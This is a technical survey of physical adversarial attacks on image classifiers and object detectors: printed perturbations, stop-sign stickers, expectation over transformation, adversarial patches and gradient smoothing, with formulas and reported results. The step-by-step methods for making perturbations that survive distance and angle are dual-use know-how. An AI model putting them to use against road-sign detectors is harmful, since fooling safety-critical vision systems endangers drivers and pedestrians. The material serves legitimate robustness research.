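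The view of a box changes more abruptly. A camera directly in front of it captures only the front, but moving the camera a few steps to one side brings a whole unperturbed face into view.

FGSM changes background pixels as well as the object's, and in a printed photograph those changes stay fixed around the object. A real road sign's background, such as trees or sky, shifts as the camera moves, and the attacker can't repaint it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) therefore confined its perturbations to the surface of the sign. This restriction may weaken the attack only slightly, since Luo and colleagues had found that the part of a perturbation on the object had most of the effect.

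### Paper, light and sensors

Printing and photography alter the perturbation even when the camera doesn't move. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register a change of one or two levels. Kurakin and colleagues tested several of these effects separately in software, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 16. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of successful FGSM attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more attacks, including up to 80% or 90% of successful iterative ones. The tests didn't include rotation or perspective.

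*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) adds that consecutive photographs of an unchanged scene differ noticeably, even under controlled conditions, and concludes that attackers must compute their patterns from real photographs to be sure of success. Kurakin's results show that this isn't always necessary.

### Kurakin's printed pictures

Kurakin and colleagues printed pairs of clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet. They photographed the sheets by hand with a phone, in ordinary indoor light. Software found the four codes, warped the photograph so that the codes landed at fixed coordinates, and cut out each picture for Inception v3 to classify. They discarded any photograph in which the software missed a code, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images.

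For each attack and budget, the experiment used 102 random pictures and 102 preselected ones. A picture qualified for preselection if Inception v3 classified the clean file correctly but gave the adversarial file a wrong label with at least 80% probability and ranked the true label outside the top five. The table shows top-1 destruction rates for the preselected pictures.

| Attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
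|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

At a budget of 16, photographing the images undid 5.1% of the FGSM attacks but 87.5% of the iterative attacks aimed at the least likely class. FGSM was much less durable at smaller budgets, and about half of its attacks failed at a budget of 2. The top-5 results were also worse for the attacker, with the true label returning to the top five for 39.4% of the preselected FGSM pictures even at a budget of 16.

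Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. The preselected pictures support this, since requiring a confident mistake raised the basic iterative method's destruction rate at a budget of 16 from 40.4% to 60.0%, while FGSM's fell from 12.5% to 5.1%. The iterative method seems to reach high confidence through very precise adjustments of pixels to one another, which printing destroys.

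The choice of pictures may also exaggerate the gap between the methods. Each attack had its own preselected set, and photography alone caused more mistakes in some sets than in others. At a budget of 16, Inception v3 misclassified 18.2% of the clean photographs in the FGSM set but 4.2% of those in the least-likely-class set. Pictures that a single step can turn into a confident mistake are probably harder to classify even when clean. Still, the choice of pictures can't account for most of the gap, because Inception v3 misclassified 94.9% of the photographed FGSM adversarial images and 12.5% of the least-likely-class ones.

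For random pictures, photographing the FGSM images hardly changed overall accuracy. At a budget of 16, Inception v3 correctly classified 36.3% of the adversarial files and 36.4% of the photographs of them. Photographing the images undid 12.5% of the successful attacks but caused about as many new mistakes.

These figures say little about viewpoint. Kurakin's team pointed the camera "approximately straight at the page" and then removed most of the remaining slant in software. Any perspective view of a flat page has the form

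x′ = (h₁x + h₂y + h₃) / (h₇x + h₈y + 1)

y′ = (h₄x + h₅y + h₆) / (h₇x + h₈y + 1)

The four corner codes supply eight coordinates, enough to solve for the eight unknowns h₁ to h₈ and reverse the map. Reversing it returns each part of the perturbation close to the position for which FGSM computed it. The 5.1% therefore measures the damage from printing, photographing and resampling. Road signs have no such codes around them, so a car's camera can't correct its view this way.

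The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* says that printed examples of this kind seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle. It adds that nobody had evaluated them under more extreme conditions, so this limit reflects the range of conditions tested.

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a small scale with a ResNet-50 classifier, a colour laser printer and a recent phone. They used six pictures, five of which the network classified correctly both before and after printing. With FGSM budgets of 2, 4 and 8, the number of correct answers rose from 1, 1 and 0 on the digital files to 4, 3 and 3 on the photographs. With a budget of 16, it stayed at 2. PGD fooled the network on all six digital files at every budget, but the network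 classified two or three correctly after printing.

Xu and colleagues then computed the gradient from photographs of the prints and used it to change the digital files. A single FGSM step of 16 levels now fooled the network on all six printed pictures, and PGD did so with a budget of only 4. The ordinary attacks had weakened because their gradients were computed from the clean file rather than from the photograph. Xu's team considered printing the main obstacle, but they also used printed markers to correct the perspective, so their results can't show whether a change of viewpoint would have mattered more.

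### Stop signs at two distances

Lu and colleagues tested what happens when the camera's position changes. They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds in a scene and labels it. A car needs a detector rather than a classifier because a road sign fills only a small part of the camera's view.

They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car and cropped the signs out of the first 100. For each sign, they computed three perturbed versions meant to make YOLO miss it, using FGSM, an iterative attack with 20 steps, and the slow search of Szegedy and colleagues. FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 51 levels out of 255. They allowed such a large change to show that even a strong attack wouldn't work at many distances and angles. They also perturbed another 30 signs to fool a VGG16 classifier they had trained on traffic signs.

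They printed all the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, roughly equivalent to viewing a full-size sign 76 cm wide from 1.8 and 5.4 metres. They ran YOLO on every photograph, including those of signs made to fool the classifier. The table shows the share of signs it detected.

| Signs | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, detector set | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM against the detector | 57% | 29% |
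| Iterative attack against the detector | 29% | 27% |
| Slow search against the detector | 34% | 33% |
| Clean, classifier set | 67% | 30% |
| FGSM against the classifier | 47% | 7% |
| Iterative attack against the classifier | 40% | 20% |
| Slow search against the classifier | 67% | 34% |

FGSM signs made against the detector had little effect at either distance. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 57% of them and 65% of the clean signs, so the attack had an effect of only 8 percentage points for greater distance to reduce. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of the FGSM signs and 28% of the clean ones.

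The iterative attack gives better evidence that distance matters. It reduced detection by 36 percentage points at 0.5 metres but by only 1 point at 1.5 metres. However, the percentage of signs altered by this attack that YOLO detected barely changed. The reduction shrank because YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at the greater distance, which left fewer detections for any attack to prevent. Lu and colleagues also report that the destruction rate for this attack rose from 32% to 86%.

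Lu's team seem to have calculated those rates using only signs whose clean prints YOLO could detect at the same distance. At 1.5 metres, for example, YOLO detected 9 of the 30 clean signs in the classifier set and 2 of the FGSM versions, and two ninths is the 22% they report. If so, the rise from 32% to 86% shows the iterative perturbation weakening, at least on signs easy enough to detect from 1.5 metres. But these percentages aren't comparable with Kurakin's 5.1%, which is a share of the attacks that had worked on the digital file.

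The digital results are also a poor baseline. Before printing, YOLO detected none of the cropped FGSM signs and only 11% of the clean ones. It detected more of both once the prints stood in front of a real background. The rise from 0% to 57% for FGSM signs therefore reflects YOLO's difficulty with close crops as well as damage to the perturbation.

In contrast, the FGSM signs made against the classifier worked better from further away, even though YOLO was not the model they targeted. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 14 of the 30 FGSM signs, compared with 20 clean ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected only 2, compared with 9 clean ones. Lu and colleagues note that these perturbations were coarser than the ones made against the detector, and so remained visible at a greater distance. They suggest that each perturbation works best at some particular distance. The counts are small, but they are enough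 to show that moving away does not always weaken an attack.

For a more realistic test, Lu's team printed large posters of clean and perturbed signs, fixed them to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the perturbed signs. It labelled one as a sports ball in two frames, which Lu and colleagues attribute to low resolution and ordinary detector error. They give no frame counts for the other runs.

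Lu and colleagues have much less evidence on angle. They filmed one poster, showing a clean stop sign and an FGSM version, at close range. YOLO labelled the FGSM sign a toilet from one angle at about 20 cm, and detected it as a stop sign from all the other angles. The researchers call this a simple experiment and say the effect of angle still needs a comprehensive one.

### Did cars have anything to fear?

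Lu and colleagues concluded that existing attacks on stop signs work only in carefully chosen situations, and that makers of autonomous vehicles might not need to worry about them. A car takes many pictures as it approaches a sign, so it can take a majority vote and still stop, as long as the attack fails in most of them. Lu's team acknowledged that their attack was not ideal, because it disturbed all of YOLO's outputs, including box positions, instead of concentrating on the stop-sign score.

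The first reply was OpenAI's set of robust cat pictures. In the accompanying paper, Athalye and colleagues agreed that ordinary adversarial examples fail after small transformations, but they didn't accept that this made the threat harmless. When they held printed versions of the pictures up to a phone camera at several distances and angles, the attack still worked. Their model was a classifier, though, so the result didn't show that anyone could fool a detector on the road.

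In a 2017 study, Eykholt's team altered stop signs with posters and black and white stickers optimised to work across changes of distance and angle. They photographed the signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. One road-sign classifier labelled a subtly altered poster of a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. It gave the same label to a stop sign with stickers in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. Seven of the 15 positions were straight ahead and only two were at 45 degrees or more, so the results are better evidence about distance than about steep angles.

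In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt's own pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu's team argued that Eykholt's method had removed most of the change in viewpoint before the images reached the classifier. Cropping closely around a sign and resizing the crop to a fixed size reverses the effect of distance, apart from lost detail, and widens a sign that looks narrow because it is viewed at an angle. For the 75 cm sign turned by 60 degrees, the main remaining distortion would be that the nearer side looks larger than the farther side.

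A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the perturbation varies in size and position when it reaches the part of the network that assigns labels. Eykholt's classifiers also took pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, which gave an attacker fewer pixels to influence. Lu's team claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune.

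Eykholt and colleagues first cropped each picture by hand. They later repeated the sticker test with randomly placed crops that contained most or all of the sign. One classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 70% of cases and the other in 60%, down from 100% and 80% with the careful crops. They gave any wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Careful cropping helped the attack but didn't account for most of its success against classifiers.

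### Signs that fooled detectors

Two months later, part of Lu's group published signs of their own that did fool detectors (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). They filmed stop signs from an approaching camera and computed one pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across many frames. Like FGSM, their method used the sign of the gradient, here averaged over the frames, but it took hundreds or thousands of tiny steps instead of one.

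A barely visible change could make Faster R-CNN miss a sign in one picture, but a pattern had to be large and obvious to work across many frames. Lu's team tested both kinds by halving the resolution of the perturbed pictures and enlarging them again, which removes about as much detail as doubling the camera's distance from the sign. Faster R-CNN then detected all 10 signs with single-picture perturbations, up from none. With one of the multi-frame patterns, it detected the sign in 8 of 110 pictures, up from 1.

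They also tried faces, whose shape in the image changes as the camera moves. They fitted a three-dimensional model to each frame so that the perturbation stayed in the same place on the face. A small perturbation computed from 60 frames hid the face from the detector in all 60, but the detector still found the face in 16 of 20 frames from a separate video. With a large perturbation, it found the face in only 1 of the 20. A small perturbation optimised over many views can therefore work on those views and still fail on new ones.

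Printing the stop signs weakened the attack again. Faster R-CNN detected two of the three designs about as often as clean signs. It detected the third, which had the most extreme pattern, in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a clean sign that was smaller and should have been harder to detect. In front of trees, it found a bright version of the third sign in only 1 of 35 frames. When the signs were nearby and against the sky, it found the bright and dark versions in 48 of 51. Lu's team acknowledge that low contrast with the trees may have helped to hide the sign.

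*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) made the same criticism and avoided the problem by altering only the red part of the stop sign, leaving the white lettering unchanged. The researchers put a real stop sign next to each altered one and drove towards the pair. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame of three videos, but detected the altered signs as stop signs in only 1 of 1,217 frames. In many frames it detected nothing in their place.

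These signs still failed at a steep angle. In indoor photographs taken from 5 feet away and 60 degrees to the side, Faster R-CNN correctly detected all three of the strongest designs. Chen and colleagues explain that they had not simulated the distortion such an angle causes. Eykholt's poster had fooled a classifier from the same position, possibly because his team had optimised it with photographs from different angles or because they had cropped the test pictures by hand.

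Eykholt's 2018 signs gave similar results against a newer version of YOLO, which missed a stop sign with an adversarial poster in 72.5% of outdoor frames and one with stickers in 63.5%. On the same videos, Faster R-CNN missed these signs in 40.2% and 18.9% of frames, respectively. The claim that no physical sign could fool a detector had been disproved within a few months. Lu's original observation about ordinary perturbations held up better, because all the successful signs used large, visible patterns that their designers had optimised over many views.

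*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives a different reason not to worry much about adversarial stop signs. An attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and cars must already cope with signs that are missing or that the detector overlooks. This argument applies whether or not perturbations survive a change of viewpoint, but it doesn't address what a car would do if it mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

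More recent tests of printed patterns give different results on how much the viewing angle matters. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports similar success rates across viewing angles for altered traffic signs, but lower rates at greater distances. Its tests used A4 prints, which lose detail sooner than full-size signs as the camera moves away. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says attacks should be strongest when the camera faces the pattern directly and weaken towards the sides, though it found that some effect could remain even at extreme angles. Its patterns, made of clusters of similar pixels, generally worked better than an ordinary adversarial patch across the distances and angles tested.

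A weak attack can be hard to distinguish from one that doesn't work at all. The decals that Shrestha and colleagues designed for vehicle roofs had a success rate of 12.1% in simulation. When they tested printed decals, they detected no effect, but their sample could rule out only success rates above 13.3%.

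## Optimising one perturbation over many poses

An attack computed from one view is aligned with the gradient for that view, and the attacker cannot control how well it matches the gradients for other views. The designers of the stop signs that fooled detectors avoided this problem by optimising each pattern over many views at once. Athalye and colleagues set out the general method in 2017 and called it expectation over transformation (EOT). It produces a single perturbation that works across a chosen range of poses, but that perturbation usually has to be larger or coarser than one made for a single view.

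### How EOT works

A targeted attack on a single view looks for an altered picture x′ that stays close to the original x and maximises log P(y_adv | x′), where P is the probability that the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. EOT instead maximises the average of this quantity over transformations t, drawn at random from a distribution T that the attacker chooses:

maximise E[log P(y_adv | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

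The distance d compares the two pictures after the transformation, as the classifier receives them. So a change to the underside of a solid object counts toward d only in poses that show the underside.

Averaging the log probability favours perturbations that work in every pose over ones that work very well in a few. If the chosen label gets a probability of 99% in one pose and 1% in another, the average log probability is −2.31. If it gets 50% in both, the average is −0.69, which is better for the attacker.

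There are infinitely many possible poses, so the attacker estimates the average from a random sample and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of transformations and apply each one to the current altered picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the log probability for each transformed picture.
3. Carry each gradient back through its transformation to the pixels of the untransformed picture.
4. Average the gradients and subtract a penalty for visible change.
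5. Take a small step in the resulting direction and clip the pixel values to their valid range.

For a rotated picture, the third step means rotating the gradient back by the same angle, so that each slope returns to the pixel it came from. For a solid object, the attacker changes the texture x, and the rendered view is Mx + b. If g is the gradient at the rendered pixels, the gradient for the texture is Mᵀg, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. Suppose one rendered pixel mixes 70% of one texture point with 30% of another, and its slope is 2. The first texture point then receives a slope of 1.4 and the second 0.6. The total slope for a texture point is the sum of what it receives from every rendered pixel it contributed to.

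Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to output the texture coordinates of each screen pixel, which gave them M and b for any pose. Each new pose took a lot of computation, so they averaged over a batch of 40 poses at each step but replaced as few as eight of them.

They didn't enforce the limit on d directly. They subtracted a penalty from the objective instead:

maximise E[log P(y_adv | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

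LAB is a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. A larger λ gives a fainter pattern and a weaker attack. Unlike FGSM, this version of EOT has no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. An attacker who wants such a limit can take several steps along the sign of the average gradient and clip the result, or take a single step of size ε. The single step extends FGSM to many poses and requires one gradient per pose.

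The number of sampled poses varies. *The Outline of Deception* uses four transformations per step for its traffic-sign patches, because more would improve robustness but increase computation proportionally. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), which attacks models that control robots from camera images, uses eight.

### What robustness costs

The ten-number classifier shows why a perturbation for several poses has to be larger. Its score on the clean input is −3, and the attacker has to raise it above zero. With a budget of ε, FGSM adds 10ε to the score, so a budget just above 0.3 is enough for one position.

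Now suppose the same perturbation also has to work after it moves one place to the right, with the clean score still at −3. The weights for the two cases, written in the perturbation's original positions, are

unshifted: (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1)

shifted: (−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1)

The two gradients agree only in the first and seventh entries. Changing any of the other eight numbers raises the score in one position and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The average of the two gradients is (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), so the attacker lowers the first number by ε, raises the seventh by ε and leaves the rest unchanged. This adds 2ε to both scores, and the budget has to exceed 1.5, five times the budget needed for one position.

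The same calculation gives the budget for other pairs of positions.

| Where the attack has to work | Entries that help throughout | Budget must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted only | 10 | 0.3 |
| Unshifted and shifted five places | 8 | 0.375 |
| Unshifted and shifted two or three places | 6 | 0.5 |
| Unshifted and shifted one or four places | 2 | 1.5 |
| All ten positions | 0 | No budget is enough |

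In the last row, the effects over all ten positions always add up to zero, so a gain in one position means a loss in another.

For a real classifier, let hₖ be the gradient in pose k, carried back to the original picture. The perturbation's predicted effect in that pose is hₖ · δ. Suppose there are K poses whose gradients all have length G and are unrelated, meaning that the inner product of any two is zero. With an L2 budget of B, an attack on one pose achieves an effect of BG. For all K poses together, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

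Σₖ hₖ · δ ≤ B‖Σₖ hₖ‖₂ = BG√K

The average effect per pose is therefore at most BG/√K, and the effect in the weakest pose can't exceed the average. A perturbation that points along the sum of the gradients reaches this limit in every pose. To regain the original effect of BG, the attacker needs a budget √K times as large, which is ten times as large for 100 unrelated poses.

Under an L-infinity limit, the factor is also about √K if the slopes vary independently and follow a bell curve. If the slopes are all equally steep and only their signs vary, the factor is about 25% larger than √K when there are many poses. Both figures rely on the linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as the budget grows, so they are only a rough guide.

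Related poses cost less because their gradients partly agree. If the cosine of the angle between any two gradients is ρ, the same derivation gives a factor of

√(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ))

For 100 poses, this factor is 10 when ρ is 0, about 3 when ρ is 0.1, and 1.4 when ρ is 0.5. For positive ρ, it never exceeds 1/√ρ, however many poses the attacker adds. Two views one degree apart may therefore be little harder to cover than one. A negative ρ makes the factor larger than √K, as in the ten-number example, where the gradients for neighbouring positions mostly conflict.

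Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, derived an equivalent relation for networks that perform several tasks at once, such as labelling every pixel and estimating depth. The strength of an attack on all M tasks falls as 1/√M if their gradients are unrelated, and falls less if the gradients are correlated. They also measured the joint gradient of a network that labels street scenes, which became shorter as they included more output pixels. Gradients from different tasks cancel in the same way as gradients from different poses.

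The cancellation also affects how the perturbation looks. Coarse patterns survive movement better than fine ones, so fine detail tends to cancel between poses and more of the coarse detail remains in the average. An attack optimised over a wide range of poses should have a coarser and stronger pattern than one made for a single view.

### Edited pictures, rendered objects and prints

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT against Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels. For flat pictures, they used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The transformations were rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, any shift that kept the picture in the frame, small changes in brightness, and random noise.

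"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" also covers solid objects, using ten 3D models, including a barrel, a sofa, a teddy bear and a taxi, with textures made for 20 target labels each. The rendered objects could face any direction, and their distance, position and background colour varied. The paper also tests a turtle and a baseball made with a colour 3D printer. For these two, the simulation added camera noise, lighting from half to twice the original brightness, and errors in each colour channel to account for colour differences between prints.

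| | Edited pictures | Rendered objects | Printed turtle | Printed baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Views of each | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chosen label (adversariality) | 96.4% | 83.4% | 82% | 59% |
| Correct label | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2% | 10% |
| Correct label without a perturbation | 70.0% | 68.8% | 100% | 100% |

The standard deviation of adversariality was 4.4 percentage points for the edited pictures and 21.7 for the rendered objects, a few of which did much worse than the rest. The rendered objects also needed a larger change, with an average difference per pixel, measured in LAB, about a hundred times that of the edited pictures.

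labsix, the group that published the work, announced that Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint". The photographs don't support this, since 18 out of 100 got some other label. Athalye and colleagues also point out that they chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects and moving them, not by random sampling. The 82% and 59% therefore describe those photographs and may not be the rates for all possible views.

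In many of the failures, the classifier chose a label similar to the target. The most common labels for the turtle after "rifle" were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often called the baseball "coffee" or "bakery" instead of "espresso". EOT seems to have given the objects features that the classifier associates with a group of similar categories, so a poor view often changed the label to another in that group without restoring the correct one.

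These experiments show one perturbation can work across a wide range of poses, but Athalye and colleagues don't report how an ordinary single-view attack did on the same transformations. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, made a similar comparison for adversarial patches, which are patterns that cover part of an object. They reconstructed real scenes from photographs as 3D models, fixed a patch to an object in each scene, and rendered the scene from other positions. The attacker designed the patch from one view and couldn't change it afterwards.

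Without EOT, the patches had almost no effect away from the original view. Weak transformations during optimisation helped slightly, and strong ones greatly widened the range of distances and angles at which the patches worked. Strengthening them further brought no consistent gain. Yuan and Zhang then tested the types of transformation separately. Patches optimised only against geometric changes, such as rotation, rescaling and perspective, worked nearly as well as those optimised against the full set when the camera moved to a new angle. Patches optimised only against blur, noise and compression failed in most views, as did those optimised only against a loss of camera resolution. Changes in geometry were evidently a bigger obstacle for these patches than loss of image quality.

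### Poses the attacker didn't plan for

EOT gives no guarantee outside the distribution T. An attacker who samples rotations of up to 22.5 degrees has no reason to expect success at 60 degrees, although the effect may extend somewhat beyond the sampled range. *Vision Transformers* (2025) rotated patches by up to 20 degrees and scaled them to between 25% and 125%. The robot attack used rotations of up to 30 degrees. These ranges are reasonable for a camera that stays upright, but they exclude most orientations of a loose object on a table.

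A wider distribution of transformations tends to require a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues note that an adversarial example needs a smaller perturbation to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotations, shifts and rescaling together, and that solid objects generally need larger perturbations than flat pictures. Their perturbations ranged from invisible to noticeable. At the extreme, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

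The simulated poses may also differ from the real ones. Athalye and colleagues used what they call a crude approximation of rendering and photography, yet their turtle still fooled the classifier in very different lighting. But the same approach can hide failures. Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. The table shows how often a vision transformer gave the attacker's chosen label.

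| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | 45° or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| 3 m or more | 24.7% | 20.2% | Not reported |

The printed patches almost never worked at close range and a steep angle. When Yuan and Zhang simulated the same views by warping a flat image of the patch and pasting it into the scene, the success rate was 59.9%. They attribute this overestimate to the pasted patch keeping too much of its front-facing appearance. Attackers often use similar flat warps inside EOT, so an optimisation that seems to cover steep views may not cover real ones.

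The 66.9% success rate at 1 to 3 metres shows that a steep angle doesn't always defeat a patch. The groups may differ in their mix of the seven objects as well as in angle. Over all distances and angles, the success rate was 45.3%.

### Real photographs in place of simulated poses

Eykholt's team built their stop-sign attacks with a related method called Robust Physical Perturbations. They photographed the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, then added synthetic variations by cropping the photographs, changing their brightness and distorting them. The attack looks for one perturbation δ that works across all these pictures xᵢ:

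minimise λ‖m · δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(m · δ), y_adv)]

The mask m is 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 elsewhere. Tᵢ moves the perturbation with the sign, so if the sign appears rotated in a photograph, the perturbation rotates too. J is the loss for the chosen label, so a low value favours the attacker. NPS, the non-printability score, is low when the perturbation's colours are close to ones a printer can reproduce.

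Eykholt and colleagues found that the position of the mask affected the attack. They first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few places. This showed them where the classifier was most vulnerable, and they put the stickers there.

Their results show that a perturbation can work well on average but still be weak at particular positions. Stickers designed to look like graffiti made a classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from 10 of 15 positions. Four of the five failures were at 5 feet, the closest distance, including one from straight ahead. Abstract black and white stickers succeeded from all 15 positions, but sometimes only narrowly. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

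The method also worked on Inception v3. A sticker on a microwave changed its label to "phone" in 9 of 10 positions, and one on a coffee mug changed its label to "cash machine" in 10 of 14. All four failures with the mug were at 24 inches or more.

The two teams disagree about where the poses should come from. Eykholt and colleagues argue that synthetic transformations can miss subtle physical effects that real photographs include. Athalye and colleagues reply that taking and preparing many photographs of every object is expensive, and that the approach does not clearly extend to three-dimensional objects, where the relation between surface and image is more complicated. Both points are sound, and neither team tested the two methods on the same object. Photographs suit a road sign that the attacker can visit, while a renderer suits an object that must fool the classifier from every side. With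 either method, the attacker averages over a finite sample of poses, and the difficulty still depends on how closely the gradients for those poses agree.

### Patches that ignore the object

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, extended the average to the whole scene. They optimised a small round pattern p so that a classifier would report a chosen label wherever the pattern appeared:

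maximise E[log P(y_adv | A(p, x, l, t))]

The operator A places the patch on picture x at location l, after a rotation and rescaling t. The average is over x, l and t, so the finished patch doesn't depend on any one object or background. The patch can also differ by any amount from what it covers. To make the attack robust, the attacker now makes an obvious change to a small area instead of strengthening a perturbation over the whole picture.

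The classifier VGG16 labelled a scene of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch beside the objects, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggest that the patch works because a classifier must choose one label even when a picture contains several things, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than a real object. In digital tests, a patch was far more effective than a picture of a real toaster.

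Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 random pictures and found that patches had to be larger to work on a network the attacker hadn't used. With a phone app from another company, the printed patch worked only when it filled a significant part of the view. It also worked better in some orientations, and the instructions with the printable version recommend keeping it within 20 degrees of upright. They could also force the patch to resemble a chosen picture by adding an L-infinity limit, which brings back the trade-off between robustness and visibility.

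The patch differs from a universal perturbation, a faint pattern that fools a classifier when added in the same position to almost any picture. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations were not inherently robust to transformations, so averaging over pictures doesn't replace averaging over poses.

### Smoothing one gradient

Sampling many poses is slow, so Xiang and colleagues approximate the average from a single gradient. They assume that a small transformation moves the gradient but hardly changes it otherwise. The gradients carried back from shifted pictures are then shifted copies of the original gradient, and taking their weighted average blurs it. This blur takes one convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours.

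Rotation needs another step, because it moves points near the edge of a picture further than points near the centre. Xiang and colleagues convert the gradient to polar coordinates, which give each point's angle and distance from the centre. Rotating the picture shifts every point by the same amount along the angle axis, and a small change of scale is roughly a shift along the distance axis. They can therefore blur the gradient in polar coordinates and convert it back:

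G ≈ P⁻¹(Λ_q ∗ P(Λ_t ∗ g))

Here g is the ordinary gradient, ∗ is convolution, Λ_t is the blur for shifts, P converts to polar coordinates, and Λ_q is the blur for rotation and scale. Both blurs cover 15 by 15 cells and give nearby positions more weight. The one-step attack then adds ε · sign(G) to the picture, just as FGSM adds ε · sign(g).

The table shows success rates against Inception v3, the network used to build the attacks, with a budget of 16 levels for the gradient attacks.

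| Attack | −30° | −15° | 0° | 15° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.6% | 71.3% | 79.9% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Smoothed FGSM | 83.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| PGD | 60.0% | 75.2% | 100% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
| Smoothed PGD | 85.2% | 90.3% | 100% | 88.7% | 84.6% |
| EOT | 82.1% | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.4% |

Smoothing raised FGSM's success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points on rotated pictures but lowered it by about 17 points on upright ones. The blur removes fine detail that matched the upright gradient, and FGSM has only one step to compensate. PGD gained up to 28 points at 30 degrees and still succeeded on every upright picture, because it could adjust the perturbation over ten steps.

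The gain for FGSM may have little to do with alignment. At 30 degrees, smoothed FGSM succeeded about 81% of the time on both Inception v3 and Inception v4, though the attacker had not used Inception v4. A perturbation that stayed aligned with Inception v3's gradient should have done better on Inception v3 than on Inception v4. More likely, blurring the gradient produced a coarse pattern that disturbs both networks, especially when the object is already harder to recognise.

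The strongest attack combined smoothing with the diverse input method, which already worked well under rotation. At 30 degrees, smoothing raised its success rate on Inception v3 by less than one percentage point. When the pictures were also shifted and reduced to half size, smoothing raised the success rate from 70.7% to 90.0%.

EOT's success rate was almost the same at every angle, as expected from its objective, but it was below the 100% that PGD reached on upright pictures. Xiang and colleagues ran EOT with 50 samples and 50 steps, which took 56,580 seconds for 1,000 pictures, compared with 566 seconds for their best attack. They report that their attack's success rate was 35.5 points higher than EOT's, averaged over three networks, two of which the attacker had not used. The gain on Inception v3 alone was 16 points.

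The comparison may also be unfair to EOT. EOT fooled the adversarially trained network only about 10% of the time at every angle, while plain FGSM reached about 40% at 30 degrees. The penalty for visible change may have made EOT's perturbations much fainter than those of the other attacks, which used the full 16 levels. Xiang and colleagues don't report the size of EOT's perturbations, so the difference in success can't be attributed to the method alone, though the difference in computing time is harder to dispute.

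They also printed all 1,000 adversarial pictures and photographed them in three arrangements.

| Attack | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, 5°, 0.9 scale | Accuracy, 15°, 0.8 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 24.3% | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| Diverse input | 11.8% | 12.7% | 15.3% |
| Smoothed diverse input | 10.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |

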